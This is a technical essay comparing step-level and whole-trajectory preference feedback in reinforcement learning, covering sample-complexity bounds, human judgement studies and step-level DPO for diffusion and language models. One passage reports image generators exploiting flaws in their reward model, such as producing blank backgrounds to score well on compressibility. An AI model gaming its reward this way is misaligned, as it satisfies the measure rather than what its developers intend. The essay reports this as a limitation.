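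A system that collects its own data can't assume good coverage, because it has to find the informative states first. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* measures the difficulty of this search by *coverability*. Each step has a distribution over states and actions that comes closest to covering every policy. Coverability is the largest factor, across all steps, by which any policy can visit a state-action pair more often than that distribution does. It never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, however many trajectories there are. If a prompt writer can choose among 833 phrases at every step and the state is the step number, coverability is 833, even though the number of complete prompts exceeds $10^{17}$.

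With numerical outcomes, totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and function classes with about $d$ parameters, the paper's algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, up to logarithms and constants. This is only about a factor of $H$ worse than the result for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. The function classes must contain the true rewards and optimal values, and a further class must be able to represent the result of looking one step ahead from any candidate value function.

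The bound is polynomial but far too large to be practical. With 833 phrases, 768 parameters, six steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it comes to about 14 billion runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

In each round the algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together, favouring pairs that predict a high return and still fit the data. For each $h$, it then follows the resulting policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Choosing the two functions together matters because an algorithm that fits the reward first and then explores optimistically with that fit can get stuck in a region that never provides the data needed to correct the reward.

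The joint choice requires solving a maximization problem with a minimization inside it, which the paper describes as computationally inefficient. The problem is simpler when transitions are deterministic, as they are when writing a prompt. The reward of a step then equals the total reward from taking that step's action and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the optimal total from the next state, so the system can fit the observed totals with a value function alone. This simpler maximization may still be hard for a complicated class of functions.

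The extension to comparisons has a similar rate. In each question, the user compares a run from the exploring policy with a run from the reference policy. The bound hides constants that depend on $\beta$, the user's sensitivity to differences in total reward. Since totals lie between 0 and 1, the largest gap in the logit model is $\beta$. If a user cares equally about each step however long the run is, $\beta$ must grow in proportion to $H$. If the hidden constant depends on $\kappa$, as in the earlier bounds, it would then grow exponentially in $H$. The equivalence between numerical and comparative feedback is therefore clearest when total reward has a fixed range and the user is not too sensitive to it. Comparing with a fixed reference also causes the saturation problem described above once the exploring policy is much better than the reference.

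### When step feedback is exponentially better

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* also proves that learning from outcome labels sometimes takes far more runs than learning from step rewards. It constructs problems with two steps, known transitions and rewards that depend on $d$ unknown parameters through a nonlinear function. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough with numerical step rewards, but with numerical outcomes, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of runs exponential in $d$.

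A simpler example illustrates the mechanism. At step 1, the system chooses a vector $a$ of length 1, and $\theta$ is a hidden vector of the same length. Let $x = \theta\cdot a$, and let the rewards be

$$r_1 = \frac{1+x}{4}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1-x}{4} + \max\left(0,\ x-\tfrac12\right).$$

The first reward is linear in $x$, so trying $d$ suitable vectors reveals $\theta$. In the total, however, the linear parts cancel and leave

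$$r_1 + r_2 = \frac12 + \max\left(0,\ x-\tfrac12\right).$$

Every vector more than 60 degrees from $\theta$ gives a total of exactly 1/2. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random vector in 250,000 lies within 60 degrees of $\theta$. Until the system finds one, the totals don't indicate where to look.

Comparing whole trajectories doesn't help in this example. Two runs outside that region have equal totals, so the user is equally likely to choose either. A state comparison at step 1 still depends on the difference in $x$ and gives useful information immediately. The advantage of step feedback can therefore be exponential for comparisons as well as for numerical feedback.

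This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, because coverability is also exponential in $d$ here. No single distribution can come close to covering all the directions a policy might choose. The example also depends on a nonlinear reward. Under the linear, additive model of Schacht and colleagues, a run's total reward is linear in the same weights as the rewards of its steps, so a part of the reward that cancels in all totals can't affect which run is best.

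### Statistical, computational and technical obstacles

The failure of standard bandit proofs was a technical obstacle, and so is at least one factor of $\kappa$ in Zhu and colleagues' bound. Learning from existing data also turned out not to require coverage of every complete trajectory. None of this shows that an answer about a whole trajectory contains too little information.

The main difficulty in searching for the best pair of policies is computational. A whole-trajectory question can be very informative even when no efficient method is known for finding it. Random draws, pools of trajectories and cautious policies avoid the exact search, but they lead to weaker questions or a narrower goal. State comparisons help here because they let a planner optimize a good approximation directly.

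Learning from a single answer per run can require more data than learning from an answer at every step, by a factor polynomial in $H$. The data needed can grow exponentially in $H$ if every available pair of runs differs greatly in value and the task requires accurate weights. It can also grow exponentially in the number of parameters if nonlinear rewards cancel in the total. If a task is deterministic, as writing prompts is, and its rewards are linear and additive, the system can avoid both kinds of exponential growth by comparing complete outputs that differ in only one phrase.

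## How people judge moments and sequences

The results so far concern an idealized user. To learn from state comparisons, a system has to assume that she sees everything relevant about a state, ignores how the run got there and where it might go, and answers each question independently. It also has to assume that her answers follow the logit formula with fixed weights. Experiments with people contradict some of these assumptions and leave others untested. Models of whole-trajectory comparisons rely on several of the same assumptions, and usually also assume that the order of events doesn't matter.

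### What the user can see

A picture of a state may leave out something the reward depends on. For example, a photograph of a robot's leg in mid-swing doesn't show how fast the leg is moving. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on tasks whose rewards depend on positions, distances and velocities. They removed the tasks' standard penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because a person watching the robot can't see them.

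Christiano and colleagues had human raters compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context. With human raters, the system never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, and they suspect this is because short clips of the game are confusing.

Missing context may matter most when a scene is ambiguous. In *Recognizing Human Internal States* (2019), raters watched short clips showing either the full scene or only the movements, and judged how engaged the people were. They agreed about equally well in both conditions when the behaviour was clearly purposeful or there was no play at all, but agreed poorly on aimless behaviour when they saw only the movements. This is weak evidence because each clip had only two to four raters.

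Missing information can bias answers in one direction instead of making them look random. A rater who assumes that every leaning robot is about to fall will consistently pick the upright one, and the system will learn that she dislikes leaning rather than falling.

### When the past changes the answer

The right answer for the same screen can depend on what happened earlier. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked annotators whether an AI agent should answer a user's latest question directly or first call a tool for up-to-date information. They judged each conversation with three different time gaps before that question. For example, a share price from a minute ago may be good enough, while one from last week is not. In the study, an annotator counts as inconsistent if she wants the tool after a short gap but a direct answer after a much longer one.

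If the state leaves out the elapsed time, the system assigns all three answers to the same state and learns an average that may be wrong for every gap. Adding the elapsed time to the state solves this problem. A similar fix is harder when the relevant history is a joke the user has already heard or a style she is getting tired of, because the designer may not know what to add.

Some researchers change the choice model instead. In 2023, Kim and colleagues proposed that people judge a segment by a weighted sum of rewards, where each reward may depend on earlier events, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Such a model can represent a joke that is funny only once. But it lacks the property that made planning with state comparisons easy, because how often a policy visits each state no longer determines how good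 its runs are.

### When the future changes the answer

Raters often give credit for progress. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Random driving rarely leads to a successful pass, so this helped the system, which outperformed a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score. But the raters were responding partly to what would probably happen after the clip, while the model was fitted as if their preference depended only on the clip itself.

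Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this kind of judgement directly. They compared two explanations of how people choose between segments. In one, people go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the segment. In the other, they go by *regret*, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

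$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{s \in \sigma} r(s) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. A segment's regret is zero if every decision in it is optimal and positive otherwise.

Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and a van is five moves from its destination, so $V^* = -5$. One segment takes the van two moves closer and another takes it two moves further away. Both have a partial return of −2, so under the partial-return model the user picks either with probability 1/2. The first has regret $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ and the second has regret $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. If the logit formula uses negative regret as each segment's value, the user picks the segment that moves closer 98% of the time.

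Knox and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

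| Model | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual answer, so lower is better. Regret predicts better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.57 for the answer a person gave, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for guessing. The loss treats answers of "same" as half a vote for each segment. No model can score below 0.69 on those answers, so the averages understate how well both models predict clear preferences.

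In a separate test of segment pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment whose end state was more valuable relative to its start state, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. A car that escapes a crash with a scrape may look better than one speeding towards a wall, even though only the first has lost any reward so far.

With about 18 to 90 answers to train on, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without those answers it led to worse driving than picking actions at random.

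### When the future cancels out

These results are a serious problem for a system that treats answers about states or short segments as judgements of immediate reward, but they matter less for complete runs. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models coincide when both runs begin in the same state, have no random transitions and continue to the end. Both runs then have the same starting value and no reward left after the end, so the difference in regret is the difference in total reward.

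The prompt-building task of Schacht and colleagues has a similar advantage if rewards are additive. Earlier choices don't restrict later ones, so all unfinished prompts have equally good continuations. A user who thinks ahead then gives the same answers as one who judges only what she sees. This is no longer true if phrases interact. For a user who hates mixed media, a prompt that already names watercolour has fewer good continuations than one that names no medium.

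When runs differ in length, the constant that comparisons leave unknown in every reward can also change which policy is best. In the van example, changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 doesn't alter any preference between equally long segments under partial return, but it makes driving around forever better than arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences always identify the best policies, given unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments. Preferences based on partial return don't guarantee this when runs differ in length.

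The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people recognize good decisions. The delivery game was deliberately designed to make the best route hard to find from most positions, and regret still predicted preferences better. But users who lack expertise in a field may misjudge which states are promising.

### Training people to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret during the comparison, taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" They changed it to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, and to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret.

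| Change | Intended basis for judging | People (changed / control) | Did answers fit it better? | Did the system learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
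| Train, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Displaying the number works well but is useless in practice, because calculating it requires already having the reward. Rewording takes almost no effort, but its effect was small. The last column is based on the researchers' reading of learning curves, not on a statistical test.

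People seem to find adding up rewards less natural than judging decisions. In the new game, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it. Yet training people to calculate regret didn't bring their answers closer to it there. Those people also reported more difficulty focusing than people trained in partial return. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them out, and suggest asking for quick, intuitive judgements instead.

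The team also ran a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, while a third measure, *change in expected return*, also includes the effect of luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to get people to judge by this third measure. It moved answers significantly closer to regret, but the shift toward the intended measure was not significant. Even a carefully worded question can therefore lead people to use a different standard than the designer intended.

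These experiments suggest that a clear instruction to judge only the present moment would probably help somewhat with state comparisons. The experiments tested segments, though, and a person who sees a still frame may rely even more on guesses about what comes next.

### Whether successive answers are independent

The information formulas assume that the $H$ answers about a set of runs are independent. This assumption fails if the user sticks with an early favourite. In prefix comparisons, an early misreading can also persist, because the misread phrase stays on the screen at every later step.

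If $n$ measurements of the same quantity have pairwise correlation $\rho$ in their errors, they are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With six answers per set and a correlation of 0.2, each set is worth three answers, so the 300 answers from 50 sets would be worth 150. The system would also be too confident, reporting standard errors about 30% too small. The loss is smaller if the steps test different weights. If the advantage switches between the runs, a bias towards one run can even partly cancel out.

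None of the experiments in this section measures $\rho$. The evidence on whether annotators stay attentive is mixed. Annotators for *TutorTrace* (2026), who labelled what learners were doing during programming sessions, reported that their attention declined over longer sessions. The annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) kept a steady pace through 60 pairs of stories, but their answers may still have become less careful or less independent.

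Dependence between answers also affects the studies of people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test for significance by comparing individual answers, so ten people who each judge 50 pairs contribute up to 500 observations, even though one unusual person can influence 50 of them. The effects of training are large enough to be believable, but testing the small effects of rewording requires more participants.

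### Errors and changing tastes

Under the logit model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in value grows. Real raters sometimes click the wrong button or look away, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. With two options, the probability of picking the better one becomes

$$P = 0.05 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

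where $z$ is the gap in value. It can never exceed 0.95.

The table shows how such errors reduce the Fisher information in an answer. These figures are a direct calculation and not a published result.

| Gap in value | Chance of picking the better option, logit | The same with 10% random answers | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 23% |
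| 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 4% |

Random errors remove the most information when the answer should be obvious, because most surprising answers are then mistakes. They therefore affect comparisons of long runs more than comparisons of single states. In the earlier example with two steps and a gap of 2 at each, two state comparisons gave three times as much information as one comparison of the runs. With 10% random answers, the state comparisons give eight times as much, if people make these errors equally often on both kinds of question.

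A system that ignores the errors will also underestimate the gaps, large ones much more than small ones. If a user picks the better option 95% of the time, the plain logit model estimates a gap of about 2.9, even if the real gap is 6. It would estimate a real gap of 2 as 1.7.

The size and type of human error are usually unknown. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, warns that this can lead to poor estimates of what the person wants. Some biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position, are easy to check. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), three people judged each of 152 pairs of answers about videos, with the intended answer in a random position. The people showed no position bias, but the AI judges in the same study did. Results from a simulated user may therefore not carry over to a real one.

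Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which collects judgements of generated music, found that pairs of votes on the same comparison agreed 72% of the time about musical quality. This rate would arise if everyone had the same taste and picked the better piece 83% of the time, or if everyone answered with perfect consistency but 17% of people had the opposite taste. Anyone building a system to learn one person's taste needs to know which explanation is right, and finding out requires asking the same person the same question again.

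A person's answers may change because their preferences have changed. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) treats rewards that change over time as a separate problem, with its own kind of question and a model of how the reward changes. People may also adjust their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were teaching a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they wanted it to have.

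### How long an answer takes

The best practical argument for state comparisons is that people should be able to make them quickly. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument, but its experiments use computer-generated preferences, so they don't test whether people compare states faster than trajectories.

Christiano and colleagues come closest to measuring how the time people take to judge a short clip compares with the time they take to judge a single state. Their contractors took three to five seconds per pair of clips. They describe comparing short clips as "nearly as fast" as comparing individual states, but don't report times for states. For very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and they chose the shortest clips for which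 this was true.

They also found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip and much less helpful per frame. Matching the clips' results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. The experiment used 700 computer-generated labels per robot task, computed from the true reward, so the clips' advantage didn't depend on people understanding clips better than frames. Both frames and clips came from ordinary training runs, so the test doesn't show how state comparisons would do in a system that plans which questions to ask.

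Complete runs probably take much longer to judge than short clips. Using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, in less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison therefore took less than about a tenth as long, though the tasks also differed.

How strongly a person prefers one option can determine which type of question gives more information per second. Suppose she needs two seconds to get her bearings and half a second for each step shown. Six state comparisons then take 15 seconds, and one comparison of six-step runs takes five. If one run is better by 0.5 in value at every step, the run comparison gives about 3.5 times as much information per second by the earlier formulas. If it is better by 1 at every step, the state comparisons give over four times as much, even though they take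 three times as long.

Annotation times vary widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, people compared two stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest annotator and 418 seconds for the slowest. *PlaylistEval* took 87 hours of human work, with median times of 7 to 11 minutes. In *CMI-RewardBench*, listening time depended more on how hard the comparison was than on the length of the music. So a single frame could take longer to judge than a video if the choice is difficult.

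Each of these studies used only one kind of question, so they can't show how much time switching to single states would save. In *PREFAB* (2026), every participant records their own emotions during a game in three ways, for the full session, for selected parts with a preview clip, and for selected parts without one. Applied to preferences, the same design could separate the benefit of a short question from the harm from missing context.

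State comparisons have one clear advantage over asking people to mark good and bad moments in a video. The system picks the moment, so annotators don't have to agree on its timing. The *TutorTrace* annotators generally agreed on what a learner was doing, but their start and end times for each behaviour differed by 2.3 seconds on average.

### What adding up rewards assumes

A user who compares whole trajectories sees everything, but the model of her answers may still be too simple. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) sets out two conditions for turning preferences over histories into ordinary rewards. First, the preferences must have an *additively decomposable utility*, meaning that some reward function, summed along each history and possibly discounted, ranks the histories as the user does. Second, she must judge policies by the expected value of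 that sum. The paper assumes both conditions without testing them on people.

If rewards are additive, a step that two runs share cancels from the difference between their total rewards, so replacing it with another shared step must not change which run a user prefers. This is easy to check, and the user who hates mixed media fails the test. She may prefer "in watercolour" to "under grey cloud" when both prompts end with "at dusk", but prefer "under grey cloud" when both end with "as a photograph".

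The condition about expected totals can fail on its own. Suppose one policy always earns 3, while another earns 4 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The second earns 2.4 on average but does better than the first in 60% of runs. The paper notes that the average may be the wrong standard for someone who faces a decision only a few times.

If both conditions hold, counting how many states in each run reach each level of a ranking can sometimes show which run is better, even if the ranking is all we know about the states. Suppose the levels are best, middling and worst. A run with one best and one middling state beats a run with two middling states, whatever the exact rewards are, because both runs have two states that are at least middling, but only the first has a best state.

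A plain sum of rewards ignores their order. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 have the same total as 5, 1 and 0, but a person may much prefer the run that ends well. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so it favours the run that starts well instead.

According to the *peak-end rule* in psychology, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the participants did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more total discomfort.

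If a user scores a run by the average of its highest and last rewards, the rising run above gets 5 and the falling run 2.5. Under the logit model, she picks the rising run 92% of the time, while a model based on sums predicts 50%. It is unclear how often people judge this way when they compare prompts or robot runs, because the cold-water experiment tested pain that people felt themselves. Knox and colleagues also found that end states influence preferences, but this is a different effect, because the end of a segment in the delivery game mattered for what could happen next.

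Reading habits could also give parts of a sequence unequal weight. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to follow how people read two responses before choosing one. They were more likely to reread the response they chose. Rereading was associated with agreement between annotators, while longer reading paths that looped back and forth were associated with disagreement. The study doesn't establish causation, and a difficult pair could produce both long paths and disagreement.

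A system can test for order effects by showing the user two runs that contain the same states in opposite orders, placed randomly on the screen. Under the additive model, this question provides no information because both runs get the same score. If the user picks one order clearly more than half the time, her preferences aren't a plain sum. The designer can then add the features of the final state as extra features of the whole run, which gives endings their own weights and keeps the model linear. State comparisons can't reveal order effects because the user doesn't see the order of events.

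## Step-level and whole-output comparisons in trained systems

Researchers have trained simulated robots, image generators and language models on comparisons of single steps and on comparisons of finished outputs. Several report that comparing steps works better, and one group reports the opposite for conversations. These results are only indirect evidence about the state comparisons of Schacht and colleagues, because a model or a simulation produces most of the preference labels and the step-level question usually compares two actions from the same state. The step-level systems often also get more labels or a different judge, so a higher score may have little to do with the unit of comparison.

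### Turning preferences into a policy

Most of these systems skip the reward estimate and train the policy on the answers directly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, takes a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$ for the same prompt $x$ and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

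Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred output more likely than the copy does, or the rejected output less likely. A larger $\eta$ keeps the model closer to the copy.

The Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), the algorithm in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, brings a similar idea to control tasks. For an action comparison in state $s$, it models the probability that the user prefers $a^+$ to $a^-$ as

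$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)^\alpha}{\pi(a^+\mid s)^\alpha + \pi(a^-\mid s)^\alpha}.$$

Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy that takes one action 60% of the time and another 20% of the time implies a 75% chance that the user prefers the first. If she prefers it 90% of the time, training shifts the policy towards that action.

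For whole trajectories, DFA uses the same formula with the product of the action probabilities along each run, $\pi(\tau) = \prod_h \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$. One answer then raises the probability of every action in the preferred run, including actions that did not affect the user's choice.

The main theorem concerns action comparisons. It assumes that the user's answers follow the logit model with values $\beta Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the total future reward under the best policy, including a bonus for keeping the policy random. If every pair of actions is equally likely to come up, the loss has a single optimum,

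$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,Q^*(s,a)\right).$$

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards, is designed to find the same policy. The result depends on the long-term reading of the question.

The trajectory loss doesn't generally lead to the same policy as action comparisons, although an appendix argues that it does. In the appendix, a run's value is its rewards plus the randomness bonuses along the way. Suppose all rewards are zero and a run can turn left, after which there are two ways to finish, or right, after which there is only one. The optimum for action comparisons makes the three runs equally likely, while the stated optimum for trajectory comparisons gives each left-hand run a probability of 2/5 and the right-hand run 1/5. The two optima agree if the user judges runs by total reward without the bonuses, transitions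 are deterministic and there is no discounting.

Random transitions can also make the trajectory loss favour gambling. In the earlier choice between a certain 3 and a 60% chance of 4, the gamble earns less on average. But if a user reliably picks the run with the higher total, training on their answers makes the policy more likely to gamble.

### Two kinds of feedback on different tasks

The DFA experiments never train on both kinds of feedback in the same task. The action comparisons come from six simulated control tasks, such as walking and hopping. For each comparison, the program takes one action from the system's past experience and another from the most similar state in memory, then labels the one with the higher estimated long-term value as preferred. Over 10 million interactions and five random seeds, DFA matched or exceeded SAC and had smoother learning curves. Both algorithms learned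 from the same numerical rewards, so the result supports the training method but is not evidence for asking people to compare actions.

DFA was tested on trajectory comparisons in a 5 × 5 grid where 40% of moves go in the opposite direction. It did better than methods that first fit a reward model, and nearly as well as an algorithm with access to the true rewards. Each label in the main experiment was a majority vote of 500 simulated annotators, which made the feedback unusually reliable. If one run is better by 0.5, a single logit annotator picks it 62% of the time, while a majority of 500 picks it almost every time. The paper reports the same pattern of results with fewer annotators.

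The methods also seem to have received different numbers of preference labels, although they had equal numbers of interactions with the grid. The listed settings give the reward model 5,000 labelled pairs, or 10,000 in a second version, while DFA gets a new pair in each of up to 100,000 iterations.

### Why the final image's label can mislead

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image receives a reward. Early steps mostly determine the layout, and later ones fill in texture and detail.

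Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, two 2023 adaptations of DPO, take a preference between two finished pictures and apply it to every denoising step, as if each noisy image on the way to the better picture were also better than its counterpart. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, point out that a noisy image can still turn into many different pictures. They define its quality as the average reward of those pictures, of which any finished picture is just one sample.

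A rough calculation suggests how weak the copied labels can be. Suppose the $H$ steps contribute independently to the difference in quality between two pictures, each with the same normal distribution centred on zero. The better picture is then ahead at any particular step with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt H},$$

which is 63% for six steps and 57% for 20. With 20 steps, 43% of the copied labels are wrong about the step's own contribution. The rest are right, so a model can still learn from enough of them.

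Ren and colleagues' second objection is that the two runs start each step from different images. In a simplified example where each image is a single number, the model's mean output at one step is 5.0 for the winning run and 2.0 for the losing run, and random noise changes these to 5.2 and 2.5. If the model responds similarly to both inputs, the DPO update depends on the difference between the two deviations, $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so it lowers the model's output even though the winning image has the higher number. When both candidates start from the same image, they share the same mean, which cancels, and the update points from the loser to the winner.

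They regard this as a flaw in the earlier methods, but it may be fairer to call it noise. The winning run's 5.0 came from earlier steps, and this step added only 0.2. At the start of training, when the model is still identical to its frozen copy, the updates summed over all steps point on average towards a higher chance of winning, though individual updates vary a lot around that average.

### Comparing candidates from the same noisy image

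*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPO, a method that avoids copying labels in this way. At each step, SPO generates four candidates for the next image from one noisy image. A scoring model ranks the candidates, and the best and worst become a DPO pair. SPO then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Always continuing from the best candidate, or always from the worst, left the generator with lower scores than it had before training.

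The scoring model learned from more than 580,000 human comparisons of finished pictures. To prepare it for noisy images, Liang and colleagues added the same noise to both pictures in a pair and assumed people's preference would stay the same. This is a milder version of the assumption they criticize, and it probably does less harm because a model that learns from hundreds of thousands of pairs can average out some of the wrong labels.

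SPO was tested on the image generator SDXL. In the table, PickScore is a model's prediction of human preference, the aesthetic score measures visual appeal, and GenEval tests whether a picture matches the objects, colours and positions in the prompt.

| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.95 | 5.95 | 53.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO (finished pictures) | 22.64 | 6.02 | 59.6 |
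| SPO (single steps) | 23.06 | 6.36 | 55.2 |

SPO produces more attractive pictures, and Diffusion-DPO follows the prompt better. This fits what each method compares, since SPO's four candidates come from one noisy image and share most of its layout, so they differ mainly in detail. PickScore is somewhat biased towards SPO because SPO's scoring model started as a copy of the PickScore model, but the aesthetic score doesn't have this problem. When ten people judged 300 pairs of pictures, SPO's advantage was also larger for visual appeal (a reported win rate of 58%) than for general preference (53%).

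One experiment varies little besides the unit of comparison. The candidates still start from a common noisy image, but they continue for one to six steps before the scoring model ranks them. PickScore ranged only from 22.84 to 23.06, with the highest value at four steps, and every version beat Diffusion-DPO. Segment length therefore mattered less than what the six versions shared, such as the common starting image and the scoring model. No version continued to a finished picture, so the experiment does not test whole-output comparison.

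The choice of ranking model made a larger difference. On the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO raised PickScore from 20.53 to 21.43. When the original PickScore model, trained only on finished images, ranked the candidates instead, the score fell to 20.28. Including the noisiest quarter of the denoising process lowered the score further, to 19.77. Both results were worse than the generator's score before training on step comparisons, presumably because the ranking model could not rank noisy images accurately.

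Diffusion-DPO learned from over 800,000 human comparisons, so SPO's advantage doesn't come from having more human feedback. But SPO's scoring model can label about 15 of the 20 steps in generating each new picture, while Diffusion-DPO has one label per pair of pictures. Liang and colleagues also report that SPO used 5% as much computing time as Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, including the time to train the scoring model. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) claims training 2.5 to 28 times faster than existing methods. Its scoring model is built from parts of the diffusion model itself and can evaluate noisy images directly.

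### The unit or the shared starting point

Ren and colleagues' own method, TailorPO, gives the diffusion model's prediction of the finished picture to an ordinary reward model. The judgement is therefore long-term, and the method doesn't need a special judge for noisy images.

With 12 of 20 steps left, the estimated aesthetic score was off by about 5% on average for the untrained generator, or 0.3 on a typical score of 6. Only the order of the two candidates matters, as Ren and colleagues argue, but two candidates from the same noisy image may differ by less than 0.3, and the average error doesn't measure how often the estimates put them in the wrong order.

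Their ablation comes closest to directly comparing step-level and whole-output preferences. The table combines its results with their result for D3PO on the same task, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 for higher aesthetic scores.

| Training | Options in each comparison | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.79 | 0.65 |
| D3PO | Finished pictures | 6.46 | 0.95 |
| Step ranking alone | Noisy images from different runs | 6.40 | 0.98 |
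| Step ranking with a shared input | Two continuations of one noisy image | 6.69 | 1.16 |

The state comparison in the third row did about as well as comparing finished pictures. The clear improvement came with the shared input, which makes it an action comparison. The D3PO scores are averages over three training runs and the two rows below come from a single seed, so the small differences in the table mean little. Still, the results don't suggest that judging states from separate runs is better in itself.

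More labels don't explain the improvement either. The aesthetic score was 6.40 when training on three steps per picture, 6.74 on five, and 6.61 on ten, although ten steps gave twice as many step labels as five.

The same reward model gave all of these labels and then scored the results. Any generator trained this way can exploit flaws in the reward model. When the reward was how well a picture compresses, TailorPO and two of its competitors all produced blank backgrounds. Ten human judges also preferred TailorPO's pictures to those of the earlier methods, so the aesthetic gains are less likely to be only an artefact of the scoring.

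### The first wrong step in a solution

A language model can reason correctly through half of a maths problem and then make a mistake. DPO on complete answers lowers the probability of the whole failed solution, including its correct beginning. To avoid this, *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares a correct next step with a wrong one, where both follow the same problem and the same correct opening steps.

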